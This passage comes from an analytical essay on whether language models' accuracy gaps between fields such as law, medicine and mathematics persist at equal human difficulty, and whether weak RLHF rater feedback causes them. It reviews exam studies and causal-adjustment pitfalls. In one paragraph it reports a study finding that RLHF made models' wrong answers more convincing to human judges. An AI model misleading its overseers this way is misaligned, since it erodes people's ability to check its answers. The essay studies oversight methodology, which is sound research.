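The choice of unit also changes the result for GPT-4. Its lead over candidates was larger in basic sciences than in clinical sciences when measured in percentage points (43 against 38), but smaller when measured in logits (2.1 against 2.3). The candidates' averages count blank answers as wrong, and nearly 80% of candidates skipped some questions. If candidates skipped more questions in one section, part of the gap between their section scores reflects caution rather than difficulty.

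For *TurkishMMLU*, Yüksel, Köksal and colleagues (2024) collected about 10,000 five-option questions in nine high-school subjects from a government learning website that reports the share of users who answered each question correctly. They tested models on 100 questions per subject. GPT-4o scored 59.0% in mathematics and 95.3% in social sciences and humanities when prompted to give only an answer, and 84.0% and 92.5% when prompted to reason step by step. The gap fell from 36.3 points to 8.5 on the same questions, so their difficulty for students can't explain the change.

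Difficulty might still explain the remaining 8.5 points. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o scored 96.1% on the easiest 30% of questions and 80.1% on the hardest 30%. If mathematics had many more hard questions than the humanities, that could produce the whole gap. Yüksel and colleagues report results separately by subject and by difficulty, so their tables don't show whether this is the case.

The website's difficulty scale also distinguishes poorly between hard questions. A question counts as hard if at most about 28% of students get it right, and random guessing would get 20% right. Among such questions, the share of correct answers may depend as much on how tempting the wrong options are as on how many students know the answer.

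### Other examinations with partial data

*Factors Associated With the Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Kaewboonlert, Poontananggul and colleagues, 2025), a Thai study, comes close to the full analysis. It tested four models on 282 medical questions that third-year medical students had answered. GPT-3.5 scored 85% on general principles, such as genetics and pharmacology, and 62% on questions about organ systems. GPT-4 scored 90% and 88%, a gap of only two percentage points.

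Kaewboonlert and colleagues used regression to relate each model's accuracy to student difficulty, but they didn't include topic. As a rough check, their estimate for GPT-3.5 implies that students would have to score nearly 40 points higher on general principles than on organ systems for difficulty to explain the model's whole gap between the two. Students averaged only 35% overall, so their scores would have to be roughly 60% and 23%. A difference that large seems unlikely, but the slope is uncertain, and at the top of its confidence interval a difference of about 24 points would be enough.

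*Comparative analysis of large language models in the Royal College of Ophthalmologists* considered both difficulty and topic in its regressions, but its difficulty scores were ratings by trainees who had recently passed, not measured success rates. It also had only 91 questions, which it analysed as two separate examinations. *Evaluating ChatGPT-4 Plus in Ophthalmology* used 100 questions from each of 13 sections of a course and found that easy, moderate and difficult questions were unevenly spread across the sections, so a raw comparison between sections would partly reflect differences in difficulty.

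Question format can reverse a difference between topics. In *Artificial Intelligence vs. Human Cognition*, ChatGPT did best in pathology on sets of true-or-false statements from a European ophthalmology examination, but on questions with a single best answer, pathology was its weakest topic on most measures. There were only 48 single-best-answer questions, so chance may have contributed.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared eight models with 42 students on three essay questions from the Thai bar examination. The models averaged 13.1 points out of 30 and the students 12.0. The first question was hardest for the models because it required distinguishing the rules for managing a partnership from those for its liability to outsiders. On the other two, the models matched or beat the students on average. The models' lead over people therefore varies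 within law, but three questions from one field can't show whether models are weaker in law than in other fields.

Difficulty labels are a poor substitute for human results. *MEENA (PersianMMMU)* (2025), a benchmark of Persian school examinations, sorts questions into five difficulty levels. In three of its sets of human results, people scored 8 to 25 points higher on "difficult" questions than on "relatively difficult" ones. Adjusting by those labels would treat the questions people found easier as harder.

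Brazil's ENEM examination has better data. According to *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026), its official difficulty estimates come from large numbers of students and cover all four subject areas. The study tests models on predicting these difficulties and does not compare their errors in answering the questions across subjects. Anyone using the estimates for that comparison would first have to check that all four areas are on one scale.

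### Earlier results from Japan and Taiwan

Two older studies found gaps between fields that grew after adjustment for human difficulty. The models they tested are long out of date, so the results are weak evidence about current systems, but they show that differences in difficulty can hide a gap as well as create one.

*Performance Comparison of ChatGPT-4 and Japanese Medical Residents* (Watari, Takagi and colleagues, 2023) used 137 questions from three years of an examination that 11,733 second-year residents had taken. GPT-4 scored 81.3% in internal medicine and 63.2% in general practice. General practice was easier for the residents, who scored 71.8% there and 55.2% in internal medicine. After correction for guessing, GPT-4's gap between the two fields is 1.0 logits, and adjusting for the residents' results widens it to 1.9. The margin of error is about 1.5 logits because general practice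 had only 19 questions.

The slope is hard to estimate because difficulty and field are correlated in this examination. GPT-4 scored 66% on questions that residents found easy, 82% on medium ones and 51% on hard ones. Its low score on easy questions may come partly from general practice, whose questions tested professionalism and patient interviewing. In a regression on difficulty alone, what may be a weakness in that field would appear as an effect of easiness. Watari and colleagues didn't fit a regression with both difficulty and field.

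*TMMLU+* (Tam, Pai and colleagues, 2024), from Taiwan, reports human results for 44 subjects. GPT-4 scored 61.7% in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and 49.2% in the humanities, while people scored 62.9% and 69.5%. With the guessing correction, GPT-4's gap between the two areas is 0.7 logits, and adjusting for the human scores widens it to about 1.1. But the questions came from many examinations, from school tests to professional certificates, so different groups of people probably answered in the two areas.

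The raw gap also depended on the prompt. Across all 66 subjects in the benchmark, Claude 3 Opus scored 7 points lower in the humanities than in STEM when the prompt contained only the question. When the prompt also contained five example questions with answers, it scored about 2 points higher in the humanities.

### Which gaps remain

The main results fall into different groups. The gaps below are in logits, with a correction for guessing except in the Turkish examination and the comparison with Spanish teaching staff. A negative value means that the model is relatively stronger in the second field:

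| Fields compared | Raw gap | Adjusted gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain: medicine, psychology | 1.0 | 0.3 | Shrinks, possibly to zero |
| Spain: the same, against teaching staff | 1.0 | −0.5 | May reverse |
| Turkey, GPT-4: clinical, basic sciences | 0.6 | 0.2 | Shrinks, possibly to zero |
| Turkey, Llama 3 70B: clinical, basic sciences | 0.0 | −0.4 | May appear |
| French trivia: history, music | 1.3 | 1.3 | Persists at equal labelled difficulty |
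| Japan, GPT-4: internal medicine, general practice | 1.0 | 1.9 | Widens |
| Taiwan, GPT-4: STEM, humanities | 0.7 | 1.1 | Widens |

No gap clearly disappears at equal human difficulty. The Spanish nursing gap comes closest, but only if blank answers count as wrong. The main problem in Spain is that scores are nearly perfect, so a few errors determine the medical result. This problem also affects GPT-4's clinical score in Turkey, which is based on ten errors.

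Noisy difficulty scores are most likely to matter in the French study, which relied on broad labels and five people. Noise is a poor explanation for the wider gaps in Japan and Taiwan, where GPT-4 was weaker in the field that people found easier, because noise would usually make those gaps look smaller.

A lack of overlap in difficulty between fields could affect any result based only on averages, including those from Taiwan and Turkey. Two fields can differ by a few points in average human accuracy while one contains many more very hard questions. Only results for individual questions, or for each difficulty band within each field, would show whether the comparison relies on extrapolation.

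No published study appears to have fully tested whether gaps between fields remain at equal human difficulty. A full test would need measured human accuracy on every item, the same people answering in both fields, and a regression that includes difficulty, field and their interaction, with a margin of error for the gap. The Spanish study measured difficulty for four professions, but each had different candidates, and the analysis had no term for profession. The British ophthalmology study considered both topic and difficulty, but it used difficulty ratings and covered only one specialty. METR's time horizons and ADeLe's profiles compare more fields, but METR uses working time and ADeLe uses rated demands instead of human accuracy.

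The Turkish school questions are probably the easiest place to start, since the dataset records the subject and student success rate of nearly 10,000 items. However, those rates come only from students who chose to practise each subject online. GPT-4o also averaged 88% on the sample in 2024, so current models may make too few errors for a precise comparison.

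## What an adjusted gap shows about human oversight

Suppose a full test found that a model makes more errors in law than in mathematics on questions that people find equally hard. Someone worried about human oversight might argue that RLHF taught the model to give more wrong answers in law, because it relies on raters, who judge legal answers less accurately than mathematical ones.

The early steps of this argument are plausible. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues asked people, mostly non-experts, to check models' answers on the five kinds of task in ReliabilityBench. These checkers reliably caught wrong answers only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where checking is simple. Early RLHF also did little to match raters to subjects. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), researchers at Anthropic chose crowdworkers in 2022 mainly for the sophistication and variety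 of their dialogues, and banned only a few for very poor work.

The last step is harder to establish, because several causes can produce the same gap.

### The causal paths

Raters usually judge answers to similar questions, not to the test items themselves. Model errors on those items can then arise in at least four ways:

- Hard questions cause model errors directly, whatever the feedback.
- Hard questions also cause rater mistakes, which worsen the feedback and lead to model errors.
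- Questions that need specialist knowledge cause mistakes by raters who lack it, even if specialists find the questions easy.
- Specialist subjects often have less training text, which causes model errors however good the raters are.

Feedback quality also depends on the answers that raters compare. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) derives the share of correct preference labels from the square of the rater's ability multiplied by the variance in answer quality. The share is about 73% when this product is 2 and 84% when it is 10. Even expert raters can therefore give poor feedback in a field where the model's answers are all about equally good.

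Question difficulty is a confounder because it causes both poor feedback and model errors. A researcher who ignores it will blame raters for errors that hard questions would have caused anyway. According to *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2024), an adjustment should block the non-causal paths between a cause and an outcome and leave the causal paths open. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) adds that researchers can't choose the right control variables until they decide which effect they want to estimate and how the variables influence each other. Here, the adjustment has to remove differences in difficulty but keep differences in how well raters judge.

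### When the difficulty scale measures the raters

If the reference group resembles the raters, its accuracy roughly measures rater accuracy, which is a step on the causal path. Adjusting for it removes much of the effect the researcher is looking for. Cinelli and colleagues call this overcontrol bias.

Let d be an item's difficulty for experts and n its difficulty for novices like the raters. Suppose that

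log-odds of model error = −2 + 0.5·d + 0.3·n

The second term is the direct effect of difficulty, and the third is the effect of weak feedback. In field A, novices find each item as hard as experts do, so n = d. In field B, novices find each item 2 logits harder than experts do, so n = d + 2.

| Items compared | Error rate in A | Error rate in B | Gap, B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally hard for experts (d = 0) | 11.9% | 19.8% | +0.6 logits |
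| Equally hard for novices (n = 1) | 23.1% | 10.0% | −1.0 logits |

The first row correctly shows that weak feedback lowers the model's performance in B by 0.6 logits. In the second row, raters are equally accurate in both fields, so the effect of feedback is gone. The B item also has to be 2 logits easier for experts than the A item, which makes the model look stronger in B.

This mistake can shrink, exaggerate or reverse an effect, as Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) explain in *Not always towards the null*. Epidemiologists often assume that it only shrinks an effect towards zero. In the paper's simulation, higher education raised women's risk of breast cancer by 2 percentage points, but adjusting for smoking raised the estimate to 13 points. Education also lowered the risk by reducing smoking, which causes breast cancer, and the adjustment removed that part of the effect.

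Answering a question and judging an answer are different skills, so the bias is smaller when answers are easy to check. For example, the solution to an anagram is easy to check even if few people could find it.

Smit and colleagues also warn that odds ratios, and therefore gaps in logits, can change after adjustment even when the added variable is not a confounder. Suppose half the items in each field are easy and half are hard. The log-odds of error are −2 for easy items and 2 for hard items in field A, and −1 and 3 in field B. The gap is 1 logit for both kinds of item, but the raw gap is only 0.45 logits, even though both fields have the same mix of easy and hard items. In percentage points, the gap is 11 before and after adjustment. A logit gap that grows after adjustment is therefore not enough to show that differences in difficulty were hiding it.

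### When the difficulty scale contains the outcome

A difficulty scale built from the answers of RLHF-trained models has a different fault, because human feedback shaped those answers. Like any scale built only on models' answers, it counts a weakness that all the models share as difficulty, so the adjustment would remove that weakness from the measured gap.

Adding models from other companies may not help much. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that different model families gave the same wrong answers on the hardest questions, possibly because their training data overlapped.

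This type of adjustment, which controls for an effect of the outcome, biases the estimated size of a cause's effect, but Cinelli and colleagues note that it can still be valid for testing whether the effect is zero. That is little help here, because an effect shared by all the models would also appear as zero.

### Causes that remain at equal difficulty

Even with a perfect difficulty scale, a gap could have other explanations, most obviously scarce training text. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* tested people and models on the grammar of invented words in several languages. The number of people who speak a language predicted the models' accuracy better than the complexity of its grammar did. Specialist fields could also lack training text.

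Wrong answer keys are another possible cause. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) rechecked a set of benchmarks and found that faulty questions or keys accounted for 0% to 93% of models' apparent errors, depending on the benchmark.

Test leakage, the presence of test questions in the training data, also varies by field. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found matches in the training data for 82% of the multiple-choice questions in an English literature exam and 2% of those in a biology exam. But leakage doesn't always raise scores. GPT-4 got 76% of the leaked literature questions right and 60% of the others, but on a law school admission test it got 64% of the leaked questions right and 84% of the others.

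Training also relies on human raters more in some fields than in others. The open model OLMo 3 finishes its training with rewards that a program can verify, which suits mathematics better than law. A gap between those fields might reflect the benefit of automatic checking rather than the harm of poor human judgement.

### Holding expert accuracy fixed

A better use of human accuracy is to compare items within one field that are equally hard for experts but not for novices. Suppose 90% of doctors can answer each item in a set, while most novices can answer the items in one half and few can answer those in the other. If the model gets 6% of the first half wrong and 12% of the second, the gap is 0.76 logits. This design doesn't need anyone who can answer questions in both medicine and law.

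With a wider range of items, a regression can include both scales:

logit(P(error)) = α + β_E·d_E + β_N·d_N

Here d_E is difficulty for experts and d_N is difficulty for novices. A positive β_N means that, among items equally difficult for experts, the model makes more errors on those that are harder for novices.

But facts that only specialists know are also likely to be rare in the training text, which would produce the same result. One check is to repeat the comparison on the base model, the version before RLHF and other later training. If the base model has the same gap of 0.76 logits, the raters did not create it.

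The design also needs many experts per item. Suppose true expert difficulty has a slope of 1 and novice difficulty has a slope of 0. Both have a standard deviation of one logit, and they correlate at 0.5. If the expert scores have a reliability of 0.6, the regression gives a β_N of about 0.24 instead of 0, because novice difficulty is correlated with the part of expert difficulty that the noisy scores miss.

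### The same items before and after RLHF

Comparing a model with its earlier version on the same items removes the effect of item difficulty without the need to measure that difficulty, as does comparing translations of one item. In the Rasch model, the log-odds of a right answer change by θ_after − θ_before, whatever the item's difficulty. The researcher then compares this change between fields.

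If RLHF raises accuracy from 80% to 88% in field A and from 60% to 66% in field B, the gains are 0.61 and 0.26 logits, so RLHF helped 0.35 logits less in B. The versions with and without RLHF share the same base model training text, so the text's direct effect cancels out, though RLHF may still help less where the model had little text to learn from.

The GPT-4 report gives results before and after RLHF for 28 multiple-choice exams. The average barely changed, from 73.7% to 74.0%. Chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%, and microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%. These two changes differ by 1.6 logits, but the margin of error is also about 1.6 logits if the answers before and after are independent. They are also the largest rise and fall among the 28 exams, and they amount to eight more right answers out of 60 and four fewer out of 30.

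The largest question sets are more informative. On 1,080 medical questions, accuracy fell from 77.9% to 74.7%. On 979 questions from three sommelier exams, it rose from about 82.1% to 84.4%. The difference between these changes is 0.34 logits, with a margin of error of about 0.31. Weak feedback could explain this difference only if raters judged wine answers more accurately than medical answers, and there is no obvious reason to expect that.

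In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison of this kind, with almost 30 pairs of models and 12 benchmarks. After instruction tuning, which trains a base model to follow requests, losses were largest in culture and general knowledge, and gains were largest in mathematics. Harmon and colleagues think the gains probably came from models using existing knowledge more readily, since base models often need carefully written prompts, although the same pattern would be expected if human feedback were worse for culture than for mathematics.

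Guessing complicates their measure of losses. They count the items that a model got right before training and wrong afterwards, then subtract the share expected by chance:

chance losses = (1 − p_before) × (1 − p_after) / (m − 1)

Here p is accuracy and m is the number of options. With four options and 60% accuracy before and after, the formula gives 5.3% of items. But a model that knows exactly the same items both times and guesses on the rest will lose 10% of items by chance. The formula misses 4.7 percentage points of this chance loss at 60% accuracy but only 2.2 at 90%, so a field where the model is less accurate can appear to lose more knowledge when nothing has changed. The net change in accuracy avoids this problem because the gains and losses from guessing cancel out.

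### Prompts and non-answers

How researchers question the base model can matter more than any effect of feedback. In *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which tests literary and linguistic analysis, human graders scored the base version of Ministral 3 14B at 2.5% and the instruction-tuned version at 34.9%, but the two versions had different prompts and output limits. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) used a test without multiple-choice questions and found that base models generally showed more knowledge than their chat versions in economics and three other domains.

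Non-answers need to be counted separately from wrong answers. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found that base models often produced text that didn't answer the question, while versions with further training gave plausible wrong answers instead. Further training can therefore raise the shares of both right and wrong answers.

### How a ceiling can mimic a difference

Suppose RLHF improves a model by exactly one logit in both fields, but the model starts at 95% in A and 50% in B:

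| Field | Before | After | Gain in points | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 50.0% | 73.1% | 23.1 | 1.00 |
| A | 95.0% | 98.1% | 3.1 | 1.00 |
| A, if 4% of keys are wrong | 91.2% | 94.2% | 3.0 | 0.45 |

Measured in percentage points, RLHF seems to have helped far more in field B than in field A. Comparing the changes in log-odds (logits) corrects this distortion if the answer keys are right. But if a few of A's keys are wrong, RLHF still seems to have helped less than half as much in A as in B, even in logits.

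The choice of scale also matters in real data. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training for warmth raised error rates by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions and 5.2 percentage points on a test of resistance to disinformation. But relative to the original error rates, the largest increases were on tasks where the models had made few errors, such as the disinformation test.

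### Isolating the raters' part

A base model and its final version differ by much more than training on human feedback. In experiments in law and medicine, *CapTrack* (2026) found that instruction tuning caused larger losses of ability than direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A researcher who compared only the first and last versions might blame preference training for losses that instruction tuning had already caused.

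*Represented but misread* (2026) lists three open base models whose developers released a version after each stage of later training: OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B. Comparing the versions from before and after the preference stage tests the effect of that stage alone. But human raters may not have caused a change at that stage. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), OLMo 3's preference data include 125,000 pairs in which a large model wrote the preferred answer and a small one wrote the rejected answer, and another 125,000 pairs that a GPT model judged.

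OLMo 3 could still serve as a control. If its preference stage produced the same differences between fields as training on human preferences, human raters would probably not be the cause.

The design is stronger if researchers measure the raters as well as the model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured both in reading comprehension and programming. Before and after RLHF, it recorded how often answers were correct, how often people approved them, and how often people approved wrong ones. To keep the last comparison fair, it used only questions the model got wrong both times. RLHF made wrong answers more convincing to people. Repeating this in several fields would show whether models improve least where people most often approve wrong answers.

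### Varying the raters by experiment

The most direct test is to train two copies of one base model on the same questions and candidate answers, with expert ratings for one copy and novice ratings for the other. Suppose these are the error rates afterwards:

| Field | Expert ratings | Novice ratings | Effect of novice ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 12% | 0.20 logits |
| B | 15% | 24% | 0.58 logits |

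Training on novice ratings does 0.38 logits more harm in field B. Question difficulty, training text and leakage are the same for both copies of the model, so they can't cause the harm within either field. Training results also vary by chance, so researchers would need several copies of each kind to separate the effect of the ratings from chance. Adding test items reduces only the uncertainty about the copies they already have.

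No published experiment of this kind appears to compare fields, but some studies cover parts of it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used the same raters throughout, varied the information they had, and measured the effect on a reward model, which learns to predict preferences and scores answers during RLHF. Ratings based only on the conversation and two answers improved the reward model by 0.4 points, and adding guidelines and task descriptions raised the gain to 1.1 points. But each condition used a different set of conversations, and reward models trained on those sets already differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, nearly as much as the 0.7-point difference between the two gains.

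Researchers also have to check that their experts do better than non-experts. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers who called themselves experts in English were right 68.5% of the time on a task about the word "they", while other crowdworkers were right 69.0% of the time. Local students with relevant training reached 80.8%. The degree of expertise may matter too. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared experts' judgements of research reports with a language model's. Agreement on whether answers were relevant was 43.3% for people with related expertise and 54.7% for specialists in the exact topic, but these figures don't show which group was more accurate.

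Simulating raters is cheaper than hiring them. *REALM* (2026) presents a training method that estimates each rater's expertise from the labels, and tests it on simulated raters whose expertise the researchers can set. The method treats each label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess. This may describe specialist fields poorly, because novices there could share a misconception instead of guessing at random.

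The results may also depend on what tools raters have. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) found that models could help non-experts with questions that neither could easily answer alone. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) notes that existing reward models often outperform non-expert raters, so only the best human ratings improve them. An experiment with unaided non-experts might therefore exaggerate the harm that human feedback does in current training.

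### Adjusted gaps as weak evidence

Adjusted gaps are still useful because they are easy to measure and need only a model's answers, while companies rarely release the base versions of their strongest models. If weak feedback matters, gaps at equal expert difficulty should be more common in fields where raters judge answers poorly. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that weak feedback makes a model worse in law, and that an adjusted gap is twice as likely if it does as if it doesn't. Finding the gap should raise their estimate to 33%. The same gap on a novice scale, or on one built from RLHF-trained models, should change the estimate much less.

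Comparing several fields gives better evidence than comparing two. Researchers could measure raters' accuracy in 20 fields and test whether adjusted gaps are larger where raters are less accurate. A correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.07 to 0.77. Scarce training text could still explain the correlation if raters are least accurate in the fields with the least written about them.

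Other evidence can make weak feedback a more or less likely cause of the errors. In the French trivia study, for example, the gain from web search suggested that missing facts were the main cause. If a model instead answered correctly before RLHF but afterwards gave wrong answers that raters preferred, the raters' feedback would be a much more likely cause.
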